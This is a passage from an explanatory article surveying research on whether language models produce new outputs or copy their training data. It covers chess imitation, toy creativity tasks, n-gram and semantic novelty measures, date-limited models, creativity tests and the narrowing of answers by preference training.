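where $K$ is the number of possible tokens and $\alpha$ is the probability that the noise left a token alone. With two possible tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, each mismatch divides a patch's weight by 3. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it divides the weight by 19. As the noise disappears, only the closest patches count.

Without the two limits, the best denoiser again copies. In the researchers' tests, more than 98.8% of the tokens in each result matched the closest training picture. With the limits, the formula and the trained networks usually agreed on the most likely token. They did so 99% of the time for two-tone digits with 5×5 patches, but only 82% of the time for eight-tone photographs with 7×7 patches. There are about 34 million possible two-tone 5×5 patches and about $10^{44}$ possible eight-tone 7×7 patches, so 5,000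 training pictures cover very few of them.

The formula also needs a correction for masked diffusion, in which noise hides tokens instead of replacing them. The exact solution uses only training patches that match every visible token, so it has no output when none match, whereas trained networks still produce one. Bechara and colleagues could reproduce this behavior by counting near matches, but they had to fit the tolerance to each network. They also used images rather than text, and left attention to future work. The patch formula therefore doesn't yet explain how a chatbot writes a new sentence. But the more general point that a network's limits determine how it fills the gaps between examples probably applies to chatbots too.

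### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

A new output isn't necessarily better than the examples a model learned from. In chess, this can be measured by comparing the model's rating with those of the players it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

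A model that imitates a group of experts perfectly can't outperform the best of them in the basic setting, where every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature changes this by concentrating the model's choices on the most likely option, which turns the average into a majority vote.

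Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each play the same three positions, and each position offers one good move and one blunder. Each player blunders in a different position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Good moves overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | blunder | good | good | 67% |
| Ben | good | blunder | good | 67% |
| Carla | good | good | blunder | 67% |
| Model, temperature 1 | good 67% of the time | good 67% of the time | good 67% of the time | 67% |
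| Model, temperature 0.5 | good 80% of the time | good 80% of the time | good 80% of the time | 80% |
| Model, temperature 0.1 | good 99.9% of the time | good 99.9% of the time | good 99.9% of the time | 99.9% |

If the model always picks the most likely move, it makes no mistakes, even though every player it learned from made mistakes. This helps only if the players make different mistakes. If Anna and Ben had both made the same blunder in position 1, the good move would have a probability of one third, and a low temperature would make the model blunder there almost every time.

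Zhang and colleagues tested this on a collection of about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small language models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

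At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. At a temperature of 1, neither clearly beat its cap. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions where the lower temperature helped a lot, as one would expect if it removes occasional blunders. For the model with the lowest cap, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

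The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays something like a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1,500 share weaknesses that voting among them cannot remove.

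Voting is a simplified description, because most middle-game positions occur only once in the data, so no other player has voted on them. Votes can be combined only if the model treats similar positions alike. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks moves, so the method can favour the best move only if the model already ranks it first. The method removes errors but doesn't add knowledge that no player had. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "but just denoising of errors".

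### Joining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, goes a little beyond this limit. The researchers invented people, places and facts and had simulated experts write about them. Since no real text contained these facts, the models could learn them only from the experts.

When the experts made unrelated mistakes, voting let the model answer more than 80% of the questions correctly, even though each of the 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts. When the experts shared their misconceptions but wrote mostly about what they knew, the model could still give nearly perfect answers by following the right expert on each topic. A model can surpass all of its sources this way, but each answer was already in the data.

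The last experiment tested the model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person works and another might know who founded that company, but neither would know who founded the company where the person works. The model had been trained on both facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote down the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

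These answers are new in the modest sense that none of the experts knew them, though they follow from what the experts knew together. Many useful discoveries are like this, such as noticing that one field has already solved another field's problem. But the questions in the experiment indicated which facts to connect, and a researcher usually has to find the connection without such a question.

### Toy tasks for creative leaps

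Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, removed the question and asked models to find connections by themselves. They used artificial tasks, so that they could check exactly which outputs were new. In the first two of their four tasks, the model has to recall a network of linked points from its weights:

- Sibling discovery: name two points and then the "parent" that both are linked to.
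- Triangle discovery: name three points that are all linked to each other.
- Circle construction: write a scrambled list of links that can be rearranged into a closed loop.
- Line construction: do the same for a chain with two ends.

The first two stand for combinational creativity and the last two for exploratory creativity. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other. Suppose a model writes 100 outputs, of which 60 are copied from the training data and 10 are invalid. If the remaining 30 include only 20 different ones, its score is 0.20.

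Sibling discovery resembles the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The word that connects shoes with spies comes last, but whoever makes up the joke has to think of it first. Next-token training makes this kind of planning hard to learn. During training, the model is given both siblings before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up which parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Because the cheat is enough to predict the parent, training doesn't push the model to learn to choose the parent first.

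The model then has to learn to predict the second sibling from the first, without a plan. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model that plans needs to learn only the links, while one that predicts token by token needs examples of the pairs. A model can still learn the task through next-token training, but it needs far more data, and with too little data the models mostly repeated their training examples.

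Multi-token training makes the cheat impossible because the model has to predict several tokens at once without seeing the correct earlier ones. Adding it to the training of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, raised the model's score nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. A small diffusion model for tokens scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. Multi-token training helped less or not at all with small versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models.

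Nagarajan and colleagues also changed where the randomness enters. Temperature adds it at the end, when the model picks each token. In seed-conditioning, the researchers put a string of random characters in front of each training example and gave the model new random strings at test time. The outputs then varied even when the model always picked the most likely token. Without seeds, Gemma scored close to zero even with temperature sampling, because it kept giving the same few answers. Seeds may help because they let the model start from one idea, while temperature requires it to keep many ideas open at every token. The researchers say they do not understand why meaningless strings help.

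It is unclear how much this matters for chatbots. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the advantage of multi-token training to shrink with more data, and they did not test models that write out their reasoning. A model that wrote "sneakers" in its notes before composing the joke would avoid the problem seen in sibling discovery, which gets easier when the parent comes first. Writing the key item first would not help with the other three tasks, because no token order makes them easy. On news summaries, the closest thing to ordinary writing that they tested, multi-token training made larger models' outputs only slightly more varied.

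### Novelty against usefulness

In these tasks an output is either new or not. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, wanted to measure how new and how useful an output is. They also used a network of linked points, but labeled each link with a letter. The model has to find a path between two given points that includes certain labels and avoids others. The required labels stand for things a good research plan must have, such as a fair comparison, and the forbidden ones stand for flaws, such as unrealistic assumptions.

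For a path of $h$ steps whose labels have probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_h$, the novelty is

$$N = \alpha_h h + \alpha_r \cdot \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} -\log w_i$$

where $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_r$ set the importance of length and of rare labels. Utility grows with the number of constraints, but is zero if the path breaks any of them or uses a link that doesn't exist. The creativity score is novelty times utility. With both weights at 1, a path of three steps with labels of probability 0.05 has a novelty of about 6.0, and a path of two steps with labels of probability 0.5 has about 2.7. But if the first path contains a forbidden label, its creativity score is zero.

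Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Scores rose with size and amount of training. Each size also had a best shape, and the largest models did best with about 8 layers and worse with 4 or 12. Small models failed mostly by inventing points or links. At 100 million parameters, these errors were much rarer and only slightly more common than other failures.

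At all three sizes, novelty fell as the number of constraints rose. Schapiro and colleagues say this may explain why language models suggest research ideas that sound new but turn out to be impractical, and that it casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of such models in their current form. That is a lot to conclude from experiments whose largest model was about 1/4,000 the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They also cite a mathematical result by one of the team, Lav Varshney, that combinational creativity in general involves a trade-off between novelty and utility. If so, people face the trade-off too, and what matters is how well a given system handles it compared with a person. The experiments didn't make that comparison, because they tested only language models.

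### Skills that never met in training

A system that can recombine freely should be able to use two skills together even if it learned them separately. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers that teach a language model a skill while its weights stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. The models performed nearly all the skills well individually. Their average accuracy was at most 7.6% when they had to apply two skills in one go, but 88% to 100% when they wrote out the intermediate result and applied the second skill in a separate step.

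Training a skill alongside particular partners helped, but mostly with those partners. In one model, typical accuracy rose to 98%, but it fell to 12.7% when the researchers replaced each partner with another block that had learned the same operation and worked well alone. In the largest model, written instructions combined better than learned blocks, at least when the two skills changed different parts of a record. A chatbot learns most of its skills together in one set of weights, so its skills may combine better than these blocks did. But the large gain from writing out the intermediate result matches what Abreu and colleagues found with two-step questions.

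Practice in combining things also seems to matter more than the amount of data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some combinations of visual skills and tested them on others. Every individual skill value appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. Training on more distinct combinations helped more than training on more examples of each. In the fictional world of Abreu and colleagues, accuracy on questions that crossed between experts also rose steadily with the number of two-step examples.

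Recombination is even harder when one of the parts is missing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills for organising data along a single dimension, then asked them to build a k-d tree, which sorts points in several dimensions. Building one requires splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The models had not practised this step, and the basic skills helped little with it.

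## Measuring how much of an output is copied

In toy tasks, researchers can easily check whether an output is new because they wrote all the training data. A chatbot's training text can contain trillions of tokens, so a program has to do the checking. Most programs split the output into short word sequences and search the training text for each one.

### Counting shared sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of an output is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training text:

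$$\text{novelty}_n = \frac{\text{number of the output's } n\text{-grams that are absent from the training text}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

Suppose the training text consists of two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the mat", and a model writes "the dog sat on the mat".

| | In the training text | Not in the training text | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
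| n = 2 | the dog; sat on; on the; the mat | dog sat | 1/5 = 20% |
| n = 4 | sat on the mat | the dog sat on; dog sat on the | 2/3 = 67% |

At $n = 6$ the only n-gram is the whole sentence, and the novelty is 100%. A novelty figure therefore means little without knowing $n$. The measure also doesn't account for meaning, so "dog the on mat sat the" is 100% new even at $n = 2$.

Reading trillions of tokens for every n-gram would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. A common kind is the suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. To find them, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Each check halves the remaining entries, so searching a text of 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 42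 checks.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues applied n-gram novelty to language models in a set of analyses called RAVEN. According to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), McCoy's team found that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, tended to copy large chunks of its training text and had trouble staying coherent where its n-grams were most novel. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues introduced Rusty-DAWG, an index for much larger training sets, and also studied how likely models are to produce n-grams from their training text.

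### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined many sequence lengths in one score, the Creativity Index. For each minimum length $L$, they calculated the share of words that are not part of any matching sequence of $L$ or more words, then added up these shares over a range of lengths. In the example above, the share is 0% at $L = 2$, because "the dog" and "sat on the mat" both match and together cover all six words. It is 33% at $L = 3$ and $L = 4$, where only "sat on the mat" is long enough to count, and 100% at $L = 5$ and $L = 6$, where no match is long enough. The index for lengths 2 to 6 is therefore about 2.67, while a copied sentence would score 0.

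A text of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 sequences of all lengths, but the program doesn't have to look up each one. If "sat on the mat" occurs in the corpus, so does "on the mat". Using this fact, the program needs at most 2,000 lookups. The search tool Infini-gram finds exact matches in milliseconds.

Lu and colleagues gave five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, the first sentence of a novel passage, poem or speech and asked them to continue. They then searched 900 million web documents for matches with the models' texts and with professional writing. They left out documents that contained or quoted the human texts, since a famous novel would otherwise match itself. On average, the human texts scored 66.2% higher than the models'. The gap was 115.3% for speeches, 52.2% for novels and 31.1% for poems. Telling ChatGPT to be bold or original made no significant difference.

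The models' matches also came from fewer sources. For each text, Lu and colleagues picked the 50 documents that together matched the most words, this time counting close paraphrases as matches. These documents left 57% of the words unmatched in human texts, but only 33% in machine texts.

Lu and colleagues speculate that language models are like DJs who remix existing tracks, while skilled authors are like composers. The DJ comparison fits the data fairly well, at least for these models, but the composer comparison is harder to support because human books also differ a lot from each other on this index. *The Hunger Games* scores 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, a slightly larger gap than the one between human and machine poems, yet few people would say that one novel was composed and the other remixed.

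### Where a model's most confident passages come from

A model reciting a passage should give each next token a probability close to 1. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) therefore looks for copying where a model's token probabilities are highest. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a high probability means low perplexity. The study used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose training text, the Pile, is public. The model continued 800 prompts taken from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. The researchers then collected every window of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9.

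Only 41% of the 4,701 windows occurred in the Pile. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long names and stock medical phrases recur. Half of the drug windows appeared in more than about 50 documents, as legal disclaimers and web formatting code also do, so many of the matches were not copies of any particular author. Across all four topics, about 20% of windows matched few enough documents for a person to read through.

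Confidence is therefore not a reliable sign of copying. The exact percentages are less certain because the study has errors in both directions. The index split words into tokens differently from Pythia, so the search could miss real matches. The prompts came from the Pile, and about a fifth of the windows repeated part of the prompt, which inflates the number of matches.

### What expert readers made of new n-grams

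All these measures cover only originality, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well n-gram novelty predicts creativity as a whole. They hired 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and 50 passages on the same subjects by two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2. An expression in a passage counted as creative if the writers judged that it made sense, suited its context and was original. The researchers measured n-gram novelty by calculating how predictable each word was from the words before it, using counts from the models' training texts of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens.

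Writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time. But they found only about 7% of all the preselected expressions original, so most expressions would be judged not creative at any level of novelty. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer judged an expression creative. N-gram novelty is a real but weak signal of creativity, which may show up in averages over many texts but is nearly useless for judging a single phrase.

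N-gram novelty also fails to identify some good writing. A quarter of the expressions that someone judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary phrases but impressed a reader as a metaphor. By contrast, GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is new, but a reader marked it as not fitting its context. In the two open models' writing, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit their context, but the human passages showed no such pattern.

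This weakens the case for using the Creativity Index to rank writers. If a model's most novel phrases are often its worst, training it to score higher could make its prose stranger rather than better.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

N-gram measures also count a paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meanings instead. They used an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For an output $y$ and a training text $C$ made up of passages $d$, they define semantic novelty as

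$$\min_{d \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. If the output's embedding is (1, 0) and the closest passage's is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the novelty is 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

The program first fetches the 100 passages in the training text that are most similar to the output. It then compares pieces of 50 to 500 tokens more carefully and divides each similarity score by the typical score of human writing that was not in the training text. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training text as that human writing typically is, and a higher result means it is closer.

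Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the training text than human writing was, especially over short stretches. When they continued 1,000 tokens of human text, the SmolLM models scored about 1 and the SmolLM2 models slightly higher. Correct answers to school mathematics problems were closer to the training text than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are few ways to write out a simple calculation. In SmolLM2, the larger models were less novel than the smaller ones.

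Davydov and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions gave more novel answers than the corresponding base models. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1%. The drop was only 8.9% when they also counted close paraphrases, which suggests that the training narrowed the models' wording more than their content. The two teams also used different models and tasks. Davydov and colleagues searched only the base models' training data, so an answer learned from the later fine-tuning examples would still be counted as novel.

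Another problem is that a more novel answer can be a worse one, as an example from Davydov and colleagues suggests. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, far closer to the training text than human writing is. The instruction-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but their reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the second answer seems worse.

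### Limits of searching the training text

A revolutionary idea can consist almost entirely of familiar phrases. If the training text contains only "the sun moves round the earth", the sentence "the earth moves round the sun" has a 2-gram novelty of 20%, the same as "the dog sat on the mat" in the earlier example. Comparing embeddings may not help much here, since the two sentences about the sun have the same words and the same subject.

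Counting shared n-grams can miss borrowed ideas. A story about an heir whose uncle has murdered his father to take over the family's software company might share no long n-grams with *Hamlet*. Comparing meanings catches close paraphrases, but it can miss a borrowed plot or method when the subject and style differ too much from the source. Finding this kind of borrowing takes a reader who knows the source, as does finding plagiarized research ideas. Even an exact match doesn't prove copying, because a model might produce a common phrase without having stored any document that contains it.

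Researchers can't run the search for most commercial chatbots, because their training data is private. Searching the public web instead makes the output look newer than it is. Lu and colleagues tried to get around this for GPT-4 by comparing its writing with text from three other models, and found that human writing scored 30.3% higher for originality. But this comparison measures how much GPT-4 resembles other chatbots, and two systems can sound alike without either having copied a particular sentence.

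### Models that know nothing after a given date

In Boden's example, a twelve-year-old who compares sleep to knitting deserves credit for the idea because she has never read *Macbeth*. Researchers can put a model in a similar position by training it only on text from before a certain date and then asking it for something people discovered later. If the training data contains no later text, the model can't have copied the answer, even in different words, so a correct answer would be new to the model though already known to people.

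In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding test, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The system would have a head start, because in 1907 Einstein had published one of the theory's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

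Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) raise Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie* but do not report trying to answer it. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They come closest to testing invention with computer programming, which didn't exist in its modern form in 1930. They showed models trained on this old text a few short Python programs, then gave them new programming problems, with 100 attempts at each.

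The models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on the web, though larger ones did better. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. One prompt contained a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. This evidence is weak because the change was a single character and the models had many attempts, but the program is correct and is in a language invented after the training text was written.

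Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, and modern editions of old books have new introductions and footnotes. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can state facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In a test with general relativity, a single modern preface explaining the theory could spoil the result.

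Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took more precautions in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from the scanned books. Fine-tuning could also have introduced modern knowledge, because developers usually get example answers from recent human writers or current chatbots. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers from old documents and rejected any that used a word not found in the source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

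To check the cutoff, they gave the model descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured how much probability it assigned to them. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, and Talkie showed a similar drop. The probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, changed little over time.

One weakness of this check is that a model's measured surprise can rise for later events simply because most of its training text is old. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, tested several models on histories that cover the years before and after that date. On its measure of how much surprise rises, four general-purpose models scored between 0.99 and 1.01, or almost no change. A model trained on a collection of older texts scored 1.09, even though that collection included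 one of the histories used in the test. Luo and colleagues also asked direct questions about later events, which is a better way to find leaks but can only find those that someone thinks to ask about.

The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. Asking a model what a person in a falling lift would feel already supplies the thought that led Einstein towards general relativity. Choosing which facts to mention is part of the discovery, and the people who write the question make that choice already knowing the answer.

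A failure would be even harder to interpret than a success, because today's date-limited models are weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions that mostly have four options, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right, barely better than guessing. Talkie got 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters as talkie, got 51.6%. Some questions use ideas and words too recent for the date-limited models, but a model at this level would probably fail to derive general relativity whatever the limits of imitation are. Both date-limited models also trained mainly or entirely on English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German.

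Better models of this kind are possible, but old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Unless training becomes more efficient, that is too little text to run Hassabis's test on a model as strong as the best current ones.

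## Creativity tests, human judges and the sameness of machine answers

Psychologists have tests meant to score how good people's ideas are, which a search for copied text can't show. Researchers now give the same tests to language models, and the models usually beat the average person. But the models' answers are much more alike than people's, and a test that scores one set of answers at a time can't detect this.

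### How the tests work

In the Alternative Uses Test, people list unusual uses for a common object. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives the example of a book used as a doorstop, a fly swatter or kindling. Scorers can count the uses and the categories they fall into, and rate each use for originality and detail. Counting makes little sense for a machine that can list a hundred uses in seconds, so originality matters most when comparing models with people.

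In the Remote Associates Test, the test-taker gets three words and has to find one word that goes with each of them. Each item has only one correct answer, which for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" is "cheese".

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program looks up an embedding for each word and averages the distances between all pairs. It usually scores only the first seven valid words. For $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

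$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\bigl(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\bigr)$$

where $\cos$ measures how similar the embeddings of two words are. Suppose someone writes only "cat", "dog" and "justice". If the cosine is 0.8 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.1 for each of the other pairs, the distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is 67. Replacing "dog" with "hammer", which might have a cosine of 0.2 with "cat" and 0.1 with "justice", raises the score to 87.

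### People and models compared

*Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) compared the scores of 14 models, each given the Divergent Association Task 100 times, with those of 8,907 people. The average attempt beat about 60% of people, but attempts ranged from the bottom 1% to the top 1%. Scores varied a lot even for a single model with a fixed prompt. GPT-4.5 beat about 75% of people on average, yet 6 of its 100 attempts were worse than the average person's.

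A program scored the originality of responses on the Alternative Uses Test. Every model beat the average person, with average scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles of a sample of 151 people. But only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses reached the top tenth of human scores. About 106 would have done so if the models had matched the human distribution.

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, used human judges instead. They asked 140 people and seven models to invent new features for everyday products such as backpacks and televisions. Some features had to meet a user need, while others had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as an octopus or a cactus. A language model then rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same plain style to hide who had written them, and the researchers recruited 1,002 people to rate them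 from 1 to 5.

The forced analogies raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. They made no significant difference to the models' average, but the models' ideas were more original than people's with or without them. With analogies, the two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 3.83 and 3.76. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may draw on distant subjects without being told to, though their experiment can't confirm this. The two best models did benefit, by 0.24 points for the most distant tenth of the pairs, when the product and the source were far apart in meaning.

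People and models also borrowed different features from the same object. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy, pickle-green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. With forced analogies, the most original tenth of human ideas were about as original as the models' top tenth, but 0.81 points less useful. One person's idea, a desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

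Models can be more original than people on average and still almost never reach the human top tenth if their scores vary less. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts the start of the top tenth at about 69. If a model's scores average 57 with a standard deviation of 5, then 92% of its answers beat the average person, but fewer than 1% reach 69. The product ideas fit this pattern in part, since people scored well below the models on average but matched them at the top. The two studies also used different tasks and different kinds of judge, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

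### Whether the tests measure anything in a machine

A high score on a word test matters only if it predicts creativity beyond that test, and even for people the evidence that it does is weak. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues note that people's Divergent Association scores correlate with their Alternative Uses scores at 0.32 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Alternative Uses scores correlate with people's reported creative achievements at only about 0.2.

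Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models and compared the models' test scores with their results on seven benchmarks of creative work. More capable models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the researchers also removed the part of each result that was predictable from scores on MMLU-Pro, a general exam.

| Test | Benchmark | Correlation | With general ability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association | Creative writing | 0.49 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.68 |
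| Divergent Association | Variety of answers | 0.06 to 0.30 (not significant) | −0.01 to 0.08 (not significant) |
| Remote Associates | Creative writing | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.28 (not significant) |
| Remote Associates | Combining concepts | 0.58 | 0.14 (not significant) |

The Divergent Association Task therefore seems to measure something relevant to writing, while the Remote Associates Test mostly measures general ability. However, two of the three writing benchmarks use language models as judges, so a good result may partly reflect the kind of writing those models rate highly.

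None of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers were. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest Divergent Association score, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity", in which a model can connect distant ideas within one answer and still give nearly the same answer every time. They also compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but cut the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97.

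A program can also score well on the Divergent Association Task without anything resembling creativity. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words by their distances in the embedding. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and models 81.1.

The test items may also be in the training data. Studies have used the same few objects, such as bricks and paper clips, for decades, and some have published the answers. Haase and colleagues suggest that this may be why models scored more evenly on the Alternative Uses Test than on the newer Divergent Association Task. Remote Associates items are even easier to memorise, since each has a single correct answer. Liu and colleagues' random pairings are less likely to be in the training data, because few people have written about combinations such as a refrigerator inspired by an octopus.

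### How preference training narrows the answers

Much of the narrowing seems to come from preference training on pairs of replies. People tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they favour replies to which a base model assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

A small calculation shows what this preference can do. Preference training typically maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty, and suppose the reward for an answer $y$ includes a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is its original probability. Among answers of equal quality, the ideal result of the training is

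$$p'(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. With three equally good answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the first then rises to 66%. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, it rises to 92%.

Developers usually train a reward model to stand in for human raters, which can narrow the answers further. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended questions. Reward models agreed with people less well when the answers were about equally good. A model trained on such rewards may learn to prefer one of several answers that people like equally.

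Fine-tuning on example replies also affects how varied a model's answers are. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test got answers that all had the same meaning. Some of this narrowing is desirable, since a factual question should get the same answer every time.

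This mode collapse, which is different from model collapse, is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

### Similar answers from different models

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an influential experiment on story writing. Writers who got help from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were more similar to each other. The writers who got help all used the same model, so giving them a choice of models might restore the variety.

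In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this by giving creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used seven models from different developers. In one test, Forward Flow, each person writes a chain of words, each the first that comes to mind after the previous one. They measured originality within each set of answers, and variability as the average distance between the answers of different people or different models.

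| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variability: models | Variability: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people, but their answers were much less varied. This difference remained when Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers, so style alone does not explain it.

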